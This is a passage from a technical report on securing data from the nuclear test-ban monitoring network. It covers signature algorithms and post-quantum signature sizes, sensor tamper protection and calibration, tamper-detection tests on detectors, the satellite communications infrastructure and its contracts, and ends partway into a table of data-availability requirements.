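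### Ageing algorithms and longer signatures

The algorithms are also due for replacement. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the Digital Signature Standard, stopped approving DSA for new signatures, though it still allows DSA for verifying old ones. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version, remains in the standard. At a common strength, its signatures are 64 bytes long, only 24 more than DSA's 40.

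Switching to ECDSA would not solve the problem permanently, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key in both DSA and ECDSA. Nobody is known to have built one, but a station's equipment may stay in use for a decade or more. In 2024 NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. The main one, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes.

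That size would hardly matter for radionuclide stations, whose spectra take up about 100 kilobytes each, but it would for continuous data, and a great deal. A short-period seismic channel, which records rapid vibrations, must take at least 40 samples a second, or 13.8 megabytes a day at four bytes per sample. The channel's 8,640 daily signatures take up 0.35 megabytes with DSA and 20.9 megabytes with ML-DSA.

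The table applies the same calculation to other channels, using the minimum sampling rates and longest permitted blocks that Coyne and colleagues list.

| Channel | Samples a second | Block length | Uncompressed samples a day | DSA signatures a day | ML-DSA signatures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-period seismic | 40 | 10 seconds | 13.8 MB | 0.35 MB | 20.9 MB |
| Long-period seismic | 4 | 30 seconds | 1.4 MB | 0.12 MB | 7.0 MB |
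| Hydrophone | 240 | 10 seconds | 82.9 MB | 0.35 MB | 20.9 MB |
| Infrasound | 10 | 30 seconds | 3.5 MB | 0.12 MB | 7.0 MB |

Except at the hydrophones, the signatures would take up more space than the samples. Compression would increase the signatures' share of the data, because it shrinks only the samples. In Güralp's example, ten seconds of compressed data take up 600 bytes, so an ML-DSA signature would be four times as large as the data it protected. If a station with three short-period channels signed the whole frame as well as each channel, it would send 84 megabytes of signatures a day to protect 41 megabytes of uncompressed samples.

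Signatures alone would add 1.9 kilobits per second to each ten-second channel, or about 48 kilobits per second for an array with 25 channels. That is not much for a home internet connection, but the array might have to use a satellite link that the Commission had sized for much less.

One remedy is to sign several blocks at once. The digitiser could calculate a 32-byte hash of each ten-second block, collect six hashes in a list and sign the list once a minute. A recipient would check the signature on the list and then compare each block with its hash. The signatures would take up 3.5 megabytes a day and the hashes about 0.3, reducing the daily total from 20.9 megabytes to 3.8. Signing once every five minutes would reduce it to about 1 megabyte.

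The disadvantage is that if the station held back all the data until it had signed the list, the first block of each minute would leave 50 seconds late. The Commission wants at least 97% of continuous data to reach Vienna within five minutes of recording, so a one-minute delay might be acceptable. With five-minute batches, the first block would be 290 seconds old when it left the station, and any further delay could make it miss the deadline.

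The station could avoid this by sending each block immediately and the signed list later. The IDC issues its first list of events about an hour after they occur, so it would normally have time to check the signatures before then. But it would have to start processing unverified data, and discard any results based on blocks that later failed the check. If the signed list was lost, six blocks would remain unverified until the station sent it again.

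Batches would also make it harder to hide selective tampering. If somebody between the digitiser and Vienna removed one block, the signed list would still contain its hash, so recipients would know that the station had recorded those ten seconds and the data had disappeared afterwards. At present, a missing block could also mean that the digitiser had failed. An attacker could remove the list too, but that would leave a longer gap.

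A digitiser that handles three channels at the same place could sign their three hashes together every ten seconds, which would cut the number of signatures by two-thirds without adding any delay. The Commission could also introduce long signatures first for certificates and commands. There are few of these, so the signatures would add little traffic, and a forger who could imitate the certificate authority would do more harm than one who could imitate a single station.

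Old recordings would remain a problem after the stations had switched. Anyone who used a quantum computer to recover a station's old DSA key could sign a false recording and date it 2005. The IDC and the states that keep their own archives could protect the genuine recordings by hashing them and signing the hashes with a newer algorithm before anyone could break the old one.

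## What protects the sensor before the data are signed

A valid signature shows that a station's equipment signed a recording, but not that the sensor was measuring the ground. If somebody unplugged the seismometer at PS17 and connected a box that played back voltage recorded on an earlier day, the digitiser would turn that voltage into numbers, add the current time and sign the result, and the signature check in Vienna would pass. Time stamps stop an attacker from resending old data blocks, but they would not reveal this substitution because the old signal enters before the digitiser adds the time.

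*Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) described the same problem in Sandia's work on instruments that measure spent nuclear fuel. If somebody can manipulate the conditions of a measurement, the signed data may be "bit-for-bit correct" and still "utterly untrue". Some of these instruments irradiate the fuel with a neutron source of known strength. If somebody swapped the source for a weaker one, the instrument would still count correctly, but the result would be misleading.

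A sensor is harder to enclose than a computer because it has to stay exposed to whatever it measures. A seismometer needs firm contact with the ground, and many infrasound sensors draw in air through pipes that reduce wind noise. Even if a seismometer's electronics are sealed, someone could still create a false signal by shaking the ground nearby.

### Where false data could enter

| What somebody does | What Vienna receives | Main safeguards |
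|---|---|---|
| Feeds a false signal into the digitiser | An old or invented recording with a valid signature | A tamper-evident enclosure around the sensor, cable and digitiser |
| Changes the gain (amplification) or the reported calibration | Real waves of the wrong size | Calibration checks and comparison with other stations |
| Moves, turns or shields the sensor | Waves that are too weak or seem to come from the wrong direction | A borehole or locked vault, visits and comparison with other stations |
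| Supplies a false time | Real waves at the wrong time | Clock warnings and comparison of arrival times |
| Copies the private key | Invented data signed somewhere else | Hardware that never releases the key |

The Commission's technical requirements limit the errors a station may have. According to Coyne and colleagues, a seismometer must point within three degrees of its stated direction, the sensors in an array must be within a metre of their stated relative positions, and the clock must be accurate to within ten milliseconds. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the permitted 5% error in amplitude changes a station's estimate of an earthquake's magnitude by 0.02, while halving the gain would lower the estimate by 0.3.

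Baldwin wanted instruments to accept an external time signal only if it was signed, but ordinary civilian GPS signals are not signed. He also described a stricter way to protect the private key, in which the device keeps the key in memory that needs constant power and erases it as soon as it detects tampering. But at a remote test-ban station, a faulty tamper switch could erase the key and stop the signed data until somebody certified a new one.

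### Locks, switches and seals

Draelos recommended tamper protection for the sensors and their equipment in August 1996, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)*, from 2014, describes equipment kept in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, which the IDC monitors through the station's data.

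Manufacturers supply some of this protection with the digitiser. Kinemetrics builds a tamper switch and an input for intrusion sensors at the site into its Q330M+ system, and has delivered more than 90 of these systems for treaty monitoring. Radionuclide stations also report the filter's position and the status of the lead shield around the detector.

A switch detects only the kind of entry its designers expected. A switch on the door, for example, would not detect somebody cutting through the wall. Baldwin considered most electronic tamper detection only partially effective, because many attacks bypass the switches. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) covers equipment used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. It describes locked cabinets as inadequate unless the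 cabinet and its lock are certified as tamper-indicating or equivalent security measures are in place. A vault that met the 2014 description might therefore not satisfy the IAEA.

The IAEA relies on tamper-indicating enclosures. These have a continuous surface, such as anodised aluminium, on which damage is easy to see and hard to repair. Seals on the joints and covers also reveal tampering. These measures work only if somebody inspects the surface, including the side against the floor.

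If inspectors find a breach, Baldwin's rule is to distrust everything the instrument has produced since its last clean inspection, even if the signatures are valid. If inspectors found an enclosure intact in March 2023 and broken in March 2026, three years of data would be in doubt. A host could exploit this rule by deliberately breaking a seal to discredit a genuine but embarrassing recording. A working intrusion switch would make that harder, because its signed reports could show that the breach happened after the recording.

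Tolk and colleagues favoured several layers of electronic detection, so that inspectors might need to examine the seals only after an alarm. They also advised signing the data as close to the sensor as possible, which leaves less equipment to enclose. At one facility, designers ran long unprotected cables from the sensors to the digitising electronics, and workers later had to install several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit.

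At a seismic station, a borehole also helps protect the instrument. An intruder can normally reach the instrument only through the wellhead, so one well-placed alarm covers the obvious route. Pulling up the instrument would also disturb the recording.

### Maintenance or intrusion?

Most station doors are opened for legitimate reasons. If staff opened each of the 293 certified stations once a month, Vienna would receive about 3,500 intrusion reports a year even if there were no attacks. Some real intruders only want to steal. In a survey of station operators that Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco presented in *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, theft was the most common form of vandalism.

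Alarms are easier to compare with maintenance records if the Commission in Vienna knows about the work in advance. The United States has a formal process for changes at its 37 stations, described in *Station Configuration Management* (Rembold, 2011). A US board approves each change to a station's configuration, and Sandia then sends the request and supporting documents to the Commission. Suppose a request says that a technician will replace a digitiser on Tuesday morning. A door that opens at 10:05 that day and closes at 11:40 fits the request, but if it opens again at 2 a.m. on Thursday, the Commission should call the operator.

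An alarm on the door may catch a thief or a saboteur, but a host that wanted to tamper with the station could do it during approved work, when the alarm would be expected and the paperwork would be in order. Checking the equipment after the work is therefore more useful. Analysts can compare the new recordings with those from the previous weeks, and the Commission can order a calibration.

### Calibration and visits

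The operational manuals for all three waveform technologies require calibration. Doury, Nikolova and colleagues (2015) explain in *Status and development of the calibration programme* that calibration is meant to trace a station's performance to a reference established when the station was certified, revalidated or upgraded. A hidden change in the gain should show up as a departure from that reference.

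Calibration can also reveal a false signal if the host doesn't know when the calibration will happen. A box that replayed old voltages into the digitiser would not produce the right response to an unannounced calibration signal. Baldwin preferred instruments that a user could challenge at any time, for instance by ordering the equipment to introduce or remove a neutron source.

The usual electrical calibration of a seismometer moves the mass inside the instrument directly, so it is a poor test of whether the instrument is still in firm contact with the ground. In a September 2025 poster, Doury described this method as complex to operate and limited, and called on-site calibration of seismometers a current priority. A visitor could place a trusted seismometer beside the station's own and compare how the two record the same ground motion.

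Sandia checks US stations, including their tamper-detection equipment, before certification or revalidation. The Commission's staff visit separately, and their visit matters more to other governments because Sandia works for the US government.

Such thorough checks are infrequent. According to Perez Campos and colleagues, the Commission has revalidated most stations only once or never, although most of the systems have been running for more than 16 years. Staff also visit for repairs and upgrades, but they do not have to search for tampering on those visits.

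### Comparing a station with its past and its neighbours

In its 2014 slides, Sandia describes a "two-factor approach" to protecting the network. One factor, which it calls data surety, consists of signatures, station security and authenticated commands. The other is geophysical analysis, in which analysts watch a station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

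Ocean waves, wind and traffic keep the ground constantly moving. The Commission requires a seismometer's own noise to be at least ten decibels below the quietest ground noise at the site, which means less than a third of its amplitude. If somebody isolated the sensor from the ground, the recorded background should therefore fall by at least two-thirds. A replay of real noise would have a plausible level, but it would not follow the current weather. If a storm at sea raised the background at every neighbouring station for two days, the station with the replayed signal would not show the same rise.

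Thirty of the 50 planned primary seismic stations are arrays, whose sensors can also be compared with one another. A convincing forgery would need the right delay at every sensor. For example, if two sensors are three kilometres apart along a wave's path, a wave from a distant explosion, which comes up steeply from below, might cross the surface at 15 kilometres a second and reach them 0.2 seconds apart. A vibration travelling along the surface at three kilometres a second would reach them one second apart.

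Comparing a station's data with data from other stations is most effective after a large earthquake. For example, the first waves from a magnitude 7 earthquake should reach a station about 6,700 kilometres away ten minutes after the earthquake starts.

| What has happened at A | What A's data show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A wave at 12:10:00, magnitude 7.0 |
| Somebody is replaying last Tuesday's signal | Ordinary background and no earthquake |
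| Somebody has cut the gain to a tenth | A wave at 12:10:00, magnitude 6.0 |
| Somebody has set the clock back 20 seconds | A wave at 12:09:40, magnitude 7.0 |
| Somebody has turned the seismometer by 90 degrees | A wave of the right size at the right time, from the wrong direction |

Dozens of stations in other countries would agree on where and when the earthquake happened, so A's data would look wrong in every row but the first. A broken cable or a bad repair could cause some of the same errors. The comparison therefore gives the Commission a good reason to inspect A, but it doesn't prove tampering.

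Large earthquakes are too rare to expose a brief deception reliably, although smaller ones help. Suppose A normally detects 24 of the roughly 100 events in the IDC's daily reports, an average of one an hour, and that these events occur at random times. The probability that A has nothing to detect for *t* hours is then e^(−*t*), which is 37% for one hour and 85% for ten minutes. A week of replayed data would almost certainly lack an earthquake that A should have detected, but a ten-minute replay would probably go undetected by this check.

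The check also depends on honest analysts. In his August 1996 paper, Draelos recommended that two people work on each event bulletin, which would make it harder for one employee to ignore a suspicious disagreement. He also pointed out that national data centres could produce bulletins themselves as long as the data kept their integrity.

### Why a small explosion is harder to check

The physical security of the sensors is probably the weakest part of this design. The overlap between stations, which Coxhead and Jepsen emphasise, is the usual answer to this concern, but it is much less convincing if the only clear recording of an explosion comes from the host's own station.

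A small explosion might produce a signal 20 times as strong as the background at a station 200 kilometres away, inside the host state. At a foreign station 1,500 kilometres away, the signal would be only slightly stronger than the background, and everywhere else it would be too weak to detect. If the host suppresses the nearby recording, analysts have only one faint signal, which could have many causes. The bulletin then lists no earthquake or explosion from which they could infer that the nearby station should have recorded something.

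The auxiliary stations may not help either. After the continuously reporting stations have provided a preliminary location, the IDC requests data from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of that location and from others likely to have detected the event. A host that prevented the preliminary location could therefore also prevent the request for data that might have exposed it.

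Governments can also use data from networks built for other purposes, such as monitoring earthquakes. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that these networks are separate from the treaty's network by design but often complement it. One of their stations might be closer to an explosion, but their data may be easier to dispute. GCN (2021) reported that researchers in Athens had found security weaknesses in several seismic monitoring systems, and that independent networks might lack the protected links that the Commission uses.

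The host also takes a risk, because it cannot know exactly how strong the explosion will be or how well foreign stations will record it. If the signal is stronger than expected, the missing recording at the nearby station becomes evidence of tampering.

### The adversary in nuclear safeguards

An IAEA instrument is often in the same position as that nearby station, because no other instrument measures the same nuclear material. So before the IAEA approves equipment for safeguards, experts look for ways to defeat the equipment. According to Tolk and colleagues, these experts assume the adversary is the facility's operator, supported by the host nation. Baldwin adds that this adversary has extensive resources, unrestricted access to the instrument and full knowledge of how it works.

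Sandia's engineers had long thought about test-ban monitoring in similar terms. Campbell and colleagues described a host that lets its adversary place seismometers on its soil. But the states negotiating the treaty did not agree on this assumption. Craft noted in February 1996 that there was no agreement on threats, and Draelos reported in August that there was still no consensus on a trust model, which would specify whom the system could rely on.

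The two systems also have different rules about who may handle the equipment. When the IAEA shares an instrument with a facility's operator, it checks the instrument and seals it. The operator may then access it only with an inspector present, and the IAEA's own staff maintain the parts that matter for security. At a test-ban station, the host's institution usually does the maintenance.

Applying the IAEA's rule to whole test-ban stations would be expensive, and a station with a simple fault might send no data until an inspector arrived. Applying it only to a small sealed unit containing the digitiser and the private key would be more practical. However, the sensor would still be exposed, and comparing its data with other stations' data would work no better for small explosions.

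### Testing whether a detector has changed

Seals offer little protection against an adversary who can open and replace them unnoticed. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues assumed that a host could do this, and looked instead for signs of tampering in the instrument's behaviour (*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, 2024). Their study and a follow-up, both led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, concern radiation detectors for arms control inspections, such as checks on nuclear warheads. Neither study tested an IMS station.

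Fuzz testing began as a way to find software bugs by giving programs random inputs. In the Berkeley version, an inspector sets a detector to a secret series of random settings and records a gamma-ray spectrum at each one. The host then has the detector for a while and may alter it. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the series and compares each new spectrum, *y*, with the original, *x*:

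χ²/ν = (1/*J*) × Σ (*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)² / (*x*ⱼ + *y*ⱼ)

Here *J* is the number of energy channels, and *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the counts in channel *j* of the two spectra. Radioactive decay is random, so the spectra never match exactly, but χ²/ν should be close to 1 if they differ only by chance. A channel with 1,000 counts in one spectrum and 1,100 in the other contributes 4.8 to the sum. With 100 and 110 counts, it contributes only 0.5, so detecting a 10% change requires collecting enough counts.

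The researchers used a sodium iodide detector and a small caesium-137 source. They made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each and tried two kinds of tampering:

- Hidden code duplicated a random 10% of the counts whenever the computer's clock was between 2 and 3 pm. A host could use this during a scheduled inspection to hide the removal of 10% of a warhead's nuclear material. The test set the clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm, so it sometimes triggered the code. With an alarm threshold of 2, the untampered detector raised no alarms and the tampered one raised 38.
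- Other code added or dropped counts to bring the total close to an expected number. The random settings changed the true total, and the code's attempts to correct it distorted the spectra. Seventy of the 100 measurements exceeded a threshold of 4. The untampered detector also exceeded it on the first measurement, possibly because the detector had just started up.

The researchers had to raise the threshold for the second test, probably because the detector's response had drifted as its environment changed. They ran each pair of series in the same place within a few hours, so a detector that spent months in another country would probably drift further. More seriously, a careful attacker could write code that acted only when it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium would never trigger it.

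The method also needs a record from before the host had the detector, so an inspector who later thinks of a new setting to test can no longer record a trustworthy original for it. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) therefore tried comparing the detector with a "golden copy", a separate unit that never leaves the inspector's control.

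They used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers; one detector dated from 1985 or earlier. After calibrating each with europium-154, they ran the same 100 random settings on all three. This time the hidden code acted only on Sundays and duplicated each count with 50% probability. The test set the computer's date to random times in the previous week, so about one measurement in seven should have triggered the code.

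Comparing different detectors made the results harder to interpret. Even without tampering, χ²/ν was usually between about 3 and 15, so a fixed threshold of 2 or 4 would have raised constant false alarms. When the researchers plotted χ²/ν against the pulse width, one of the settings they had varied, the untampered measurements formed a curve and the tampered ones lay well above it. The researchers identified the tampered measurements by eye and suggested that software could do this in future. The task was also easier than in the first study because they had duplicated half the counts instead of a tenth. Accidental damage to a detector might produce a similar anomaly.

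Radionuclide stations also measure gamma rays and process the data with software, so the idea might be useful there. Their germanium detectors would need separate trials, and each test would interrupt the daily measurements. Access would be a bigger obstacle, because the host of a test-ban station normally never gives up control of the instrument, and Vavrek and colleagues stress that the second series must take place after the host has done so.

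## How the data travel from the stations to Vienna

A digital signature remains valid whatever route the data take, so recipients can authenticate the recordings without trusting the network that carries them from the station to Vienna, the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI). The GCI still has to deliver the recordings on time. The Commission also uses it to send commands to stations and results to governments, and depends on a contractor, satellite and telephone companies, and the host states to keep it running.

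### From a dish at the station to the member states

At a typical station, the computer passes its frames to a very small aperture terminal (VSAT), a small dish with a modem and a router. The dish transmits to a geostationary satellite, which stays about 36,000 kilometres above a fixed point on the equator. The satellite relays the signal to a hub, a ground station that serves many dishes, and a leased line carries the data to Vienna. The first terminal at the Commission's headquarters and the first at a station, Sonseca in Spain, both date from 1998, according to CTBTO's *One hundredth satellite earth station installed in International Monitoring System*.

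*Using Multicast in the Global Communications Infrastructure for Group Communication*, a 1999 paper by Agarwal from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described the original layout as a tree with Vienna at its root. The tree had four hubs, two in Italy and one each in Germany and the United States, and each hub worked with a different satellite. A virtual circuit, a fixed path through a telephone company's shared network, connected each hub to Vienna, with a digital telephone line as backup. This layout needed few long-distance lines, but a failure at one hub could cut off every station that used it.

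The network was designed to keep the delay to five seconds or less at least 99.5% of the time. The signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite and back down, and the equipment adds further delay. Laboratory tests on GCI equipment around 2000 suggested a total delay of 1 to 1.7 seconds. Filling a ten-second block of data at the station therefore takes much longer than transmitting it.

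Recordings and bulletins reach member states by the reverse route, from Vienna through a hub to a dish at the national data centre, or over a land line or the internet. Every dish in a hub's part of the network receives the hub's whole transmission and discards whatever is not addressed to it. Anyone else in the satellite's coverage area could listen with a suitable receiver, which is one reason to encrypt the link.

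The amount of data is small by modern standards. CTBTO gives a general figure of more than 30 gigabytes a day in both directions, and the average for 2025 was 36 gigabytes. That is 3.3 megabits per second for the entire worldwide network, which is less than many home internet connections provide.

Reaching the stations is much harder. Hughes, the US company that runs the network, says one installation on an uninhabited island off New Zealand took seven days because the installers had to travel by navy ship and then inflatable boat (Hughes, 2023). In Morocco, four men had to carry each box of heavy equipment up a mountain to a cave.

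### Routes through host states, the internet and Antarctica

Not every station sends its data straight to Vienna. Agarwal distinguishes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Route | Who handles the data before Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Basic topology | Station, GCI dish, hub, Vienna | The GCI contractor |
| Partitioned subnetwork | Station, GCI dish, national data centre, Vienna | The contractor and the host state |
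| Independent subnetwork | Station, the host state's own network, national data centre, Vienna | Mainly the host state |

Member states run ten independent subnetworks. The GCI contractor operates only the interfaces that connect them to the rest of the network, according to CTBTO's *The Commission's Global Communications Infrastructure IV* (2025).

In both kinds of subnetwork, the host's computers receive the data before Vienna does. They cannot change a signed block undetected, but they could hold it for a minute while somebody looks for the signal of an explosion. A host planning a test could cut the link beforehand, but that would create a suspicious gap even if the station would have recorded nothing unusual. By examining the data first, the host could let harmless blocks through and report a breakdown only when the data showed the explosion. With the basic topology, each block has normally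 left the country before anyone can examine it.

Other connections use a virtual private network (VPN) over the internet. A router at one end encrypts each data packet and puts it inside an ordinary internet packet addressed to a gateway on the GCI. The gateway removes the outer packet and decrypts the contents. Internet providers can see each packet's source, destination, size and timing, but not its contents. They can also delay or discard packets, and at some stations the provider may belong to the host state.

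Antarctica needs special arrangements. As CTBTO's *Communicating with the South Pole* explains, the seismic station AS114 cannot use ordinary geostationary satellites because they never rise above its horizon. For a satellite to be visible from the pole, it has to be further south of the equator's plane than the pole itself, or about 6,360 kilometres. A geostationary satellite is about 42,200 kilometres from the Earth's centre, so it would have to drift to a latitude *φ* at which

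42,200 × sin *φ* > 6,360,

which means more than 8.7 degrees south. Satellites normally stay close to the equator, but two old ones had drifted into tilted orbits and together gave the station 12 hours of contact a day. In February 2007 the Commission filled the remaining 12 hours with Iridium, a network of 66 satellites that pass over the poles at a height of 780 kilometres. The data travelled on through a hub in Denver.

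This link depended on a single member state, because the US National Science Foundation operated the two old satellites and staff from the nearby US base looked after the station. The Commission still relies on American help to maintain its Antarctic connections. In October 2025 it asked suppliers to quote for new routers and firewalls for AS114 and two other Antarctic stations, for delivery to Leidos, a US contractor, in Colorado (CTBTO, 2025).

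### What the network protects and what signatures protect

The GCI is a closed network, so strangers on the internet should not be able to connect to a station's computer, and encryption stops them from reading any traffic they intercept. Neither measure protects much against people who run part of the network, and signatures were designed to address that threat.

| What somebody on the route tries to do | Closed network and encryption | Signatures |
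|---|---|---|
| Change or invent data | Hinder outsiders | Reveal the change, whoever made it |
| Read data | Hinder outsiders | No effect |
| Break into a station's computer | Hinder outsiders | Stop forged commands if the station checks them |
| Delay or block data | Little effect | No effect |
| Observe when and how much a station sends | Little effect | No effect |

Calling a telephone company's virtual circuit "private" can be misleading, because the circuit keeps customers' traffic separate but lets the company read any traffic that a customer hasn't encrypted. Even if the router at a station encrypts the link, anybody with access to the cable between the digitiser and the router can still read the data.

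Encryption matters less for the recordings, which every member state can have, than for other traffic. CTBTO reports that the Commission and station operators increasingly use the GCI to monitor and control stations remotely. A signature lets a station detect a forged or altered command, but a technician who logs in to repair a station's computer may rely on a password and an open session, which an intruder inside the closed network could try to steal or take over. Such work therefore depends more on the network's own security than the seismic data do.

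Someone who can only watch encrypted traffic learns little from a primary seismic station, because it sends data continuously. Auxiliary stations reveal more because they send data when the IDC requests it. A network operator who saw a sudden burst from several of them would know that the IDC was examining an event in the region. The operator might also notice a government downloading unusual amounts of data just after a suspected test.

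The host of an independent subnetwork could also interfere with unannounced calibrations, which can reveal that somebody is feeding old recordings into a digitiser, because the calibration command has to cross the host's network. If the IDC signed the command without encrypting it for the station, the host could read it, hold it back for a few minutes while reconnecting the real sensor, and then let it through. Encryption would hide the contents, but the host might still be able to tell that a command was coming. An expiry time of a few seconds would help more, although some commands would then fail on slow links.

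### Sending the data to two places at once

Around 2000, Agarwal and several partners studied multicast, which could have reduced the dependence on national data centres. With ordinary internet connections, a station sends data to one recipient, who forwards copies to others. With multicast, the station addresses a message to a group, and routers copy it wherever the routes to the recipients divide. Basic multicast does not guarantee delivery, so the researchers used "reliable multicast", which adds software to detect losses and resend the missing data.

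Agarwal expected fewer than ten recipients for the continuous data, so the savings in traffic would be modest. The main advantage was that Vienna and the national data centre could receive the data at about the same time. In a partitioned subnetwork, this would prevent the host from seeing the data first. It would help less in an independent subnetwork, where the host also runs the routers. She noted that the treaty might not allow the change and left that question to others.

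*Initial Results of the CD-1 Reliable Multicast Experiment*, by Agarwal, Stead and colleagues, describes an adaptation of CD-1, the predecessor of the CD-1.1 format. When one recipient failed, the software kept sending to the others so that one broken computer would not deprive everybody of data. It stored the missing frames separately and delivered them over a second connection when the failed recipient returned.

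Telcordia, a US telecommunications company, sent data over the internet to its own computers and to a prototype of the data centre for eight days. The prototype became unreachable six times, and the software filled the resulting gap in the data each time. Another test, which imitated a satellite link with an average delay of 1.2 seconds and 0.5% loss, also succeeded. The internet test was still running without trouble four weeks later. Most of the problems came from an overloaded file server at Telcordia.

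These results showed that the method could work, but the test used only one sender, two recipients and no actual station. The team wanted to try it next at the German station GERES, with recipients in Germany and Vienna. That required a GCI link to the German data centre, but the centre and the GCI contractor could not agree on a price. In 2001, Agarwal reported in *Discussion of Reliable Multicast Deployment Progress for the Continuous Data Protocol* that CD-1.1 had a field for a multicast address, but described a multicast version only as a possible future activity.

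A station can get much the same protection by sending two separate copies. This doubles the traffic on its outgoing link, which was a serious objection when satellite capacity was scarcer.

### Three generations of contracts

The Commission has awarded three contracts for the GCI since 1998. The first, worth $70 million over ten years, was the largest single item of spending on the verification system at the time, according to CTBTO's *Contract signed for Global Communications Infrastructure*. The contract required the network to carry up to 11.4 gigabytes a day and to work at temperatures from −40 to 60 degrees Celsius and in winds of up to 100 kilometres an hour.

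| Generation | Contractor | Size and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1998 | Hughes Olivetti Telecom | 210 satellite circuits, six satellites and 8 GB a day in 2007 |
| Second, from 2008 | Psi-Sys | More than 210 sites and 16 GB a day in 2008 |
| Third, contract from 2017 | Hughes Network Systems | 273 sites and 36 GB a day in 2025 |
| Fourth, planned by 2028 | Not named in the 2025 plans | More than 600 existing links to take over |

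The 2007 figures come from *The Global Communication Infrastructure of the International Monitoring System* (2007). The second-generation figures come from CTBTO's *Migration of Global Communications Infrastructure complete*, which also says the new network used encryption and authentication.

In May 2017 Hughes (2017) announced a contract to connect more than 300 monitoring sites for an unnamed international organization, almost certainly the Commission. The company planned to use satellites and land lines, with mobile telephone networks, VPNs and portable satellite terminals as backups. By 2023 it was using eight satellites and five large ground stations. Every site had a backup, and up to 40 had a third link.

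These backups probably explain most of the difference between 273 sites and more than 600 links. Two links at every site and a third at 40 of them would total 586 links. The number of links has therefore grown much faster than the number of stations.

The availability target has been 99.5% since 1998, which allows 44 hours of downtime a year. In 2025 the GCI achieved 96.6%, equivalent to more than 12 days of downtime and slightly worse than the year before. CTBTO attributes the shortfall largely to long power cuts and to maintenance, including the rebuilding of stations. Excluding the affected sites, availability was 99.60%.

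The adjusted figure is a fair way to judge the contractor, who cannot repair a country's electricity supply, but it is a poor measure of how well the network resists a host state. A host that wanted to stop a station's data could cut the station's power, and the calculation would then exclude that station. The CTBTO's annual report does not list a cyberattack among the causes of outages, but the organization would be unlikely to disclose one there.

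A backup link helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main one. If two links each work 97% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99.9% of the time. If they share a power supply that works 97% of the time, the site cannot be connected more than 97% of the time. CTBTO (2017) sought licences for sites in US island territories, four of which would have two identical dishes side by side. The second dish would help if the first one's electronics failed, but a hurricane or a power cut could disable both.

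### What to change in the fourth generation

In May 2025 the Commission asked companies what they could offer for the fourth generation. It planned to invite formal proposals some time after the first quarter of 2026 and to award the contract in 2027 or 2028. *Challenges of building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world*, a poster by Commission staff members Mfondoum, Linn and Saifulin, identifies balancing affordability, availability and security as the main difficulty.

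Low-orbit satellites are the most obvious new option. Araujo, in *Next Generations of the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI)*, suggests using them as the main link at selected sites, with a geostationary satellite as the backup and software that switches between the two links. The terminals are smaller than a traditional dish, can melt the ice on their antennas and work near the poles, where geostationary satellites are too low in the sky or below the horizon.

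The shorter delay would matter little for recordings, which have minutes to reach Vienna, though it would make remote repairs less frustrating. Greater capacity would be more valuable. After a day-long outage, a link that can carry only 1.25 times the station's normal output has a quarter of the normal rate to spare for the missing data, so the station needs four days to catch up. With a link that can carry five times the normal output, it would need six hours. Extra capacity would also make room for the much longer signatures that resist quantum computers.

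The most damaging problem in 2025 was the loss of electricity at stations, which low-orbit satellites would not solve. Better batteries and solar panels might therefore improve availability more than a new satellite network. The Commission asked bidders about both, and about equipment that uses less power and survives harsh weather.

A satellite dish transmits radio waves, so its owner normally needs permission from the country where it stands. The United States required the Commission to apply for licences even for stations that the US government supports, and the Commission gave Hughes a power of attorney to handle the applications. A new satellite service may need permission for the service itself as well as the terminals. Any host state can therefore delay a link inconspicuously, without touching the station, by having its regulator keep asking for paperwork. Land lines and mobile networks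 do not need a dish, but they usually belong to companies that the host state regulates.

The Commission is also considering software that would let a laptop or other device join the GCI over the internet without special network equipment. A technician could then connect from anywhere, which would speed up repairs. But an attacker might be able to enter the closed network by infecting just one of these devices.

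Some of the greatest risks come from depending on one contractor. Hughes designs, installs, operates and maintains the third-generation network. If it went bankrupt, raised its prices or had to obey a new export ban, the Commission could not replace it quickly. When the second contractor took over in 2008, it needed ten months to install new equipment and turn the dishes towards different satellites at more than 210 sites, some as remote as northern Greenland.

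A backup link from a different satellite company offers only limited protection if the same contractor manages both links. An intruder in the contractor's control centre might be able to switch off many stations at once, but could not forge the stations' signatures. For the fourth generation, the Commission wants a separate disaster recovery site that stations can reach if the core network fails. It also wants to approve changes to the network and to have direct access to the contractor's monitoring data and fault reports, so that it does not have to rely on the contractor to explain why a station's data have stopped arriving.

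Suppliers must come from signatory states, but this rule offers little protection against government interference. It allows companies from the United States, Russia and China, countries whose conduct the network helps to monitor, and any of these governments could press a supplier from its own country to delay or block data.

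## How missing data are measured and what a gap can mean

Signatures can authenticate only data that arrive, so the Commission limits how much data a station may lose and how late the rest may be.

Missing data are measured in two ways. Data availability is the share of expected data that arrives in usable form, however late. Timely availability counts only data that arrive within a set delay. A station that stores its recordings during an outage and sends them afterwards, which engineers call backfilling, can restore its data availability but not its timely availability.

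### The Commission's requirements

The figures come from CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), in which experts from the member states proposed minimum specifications for each type of station, for inclusion in the operational manuals. Coyne and colleagues repeated the seismic and hydroacoustic figures unchanged in 2012. A dash means the 1997 tables set no figure.

| Type of station | Data availability | Timely availability | Longest delay | Storage | Longest downtime |
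|---|---|---|---|---|---|
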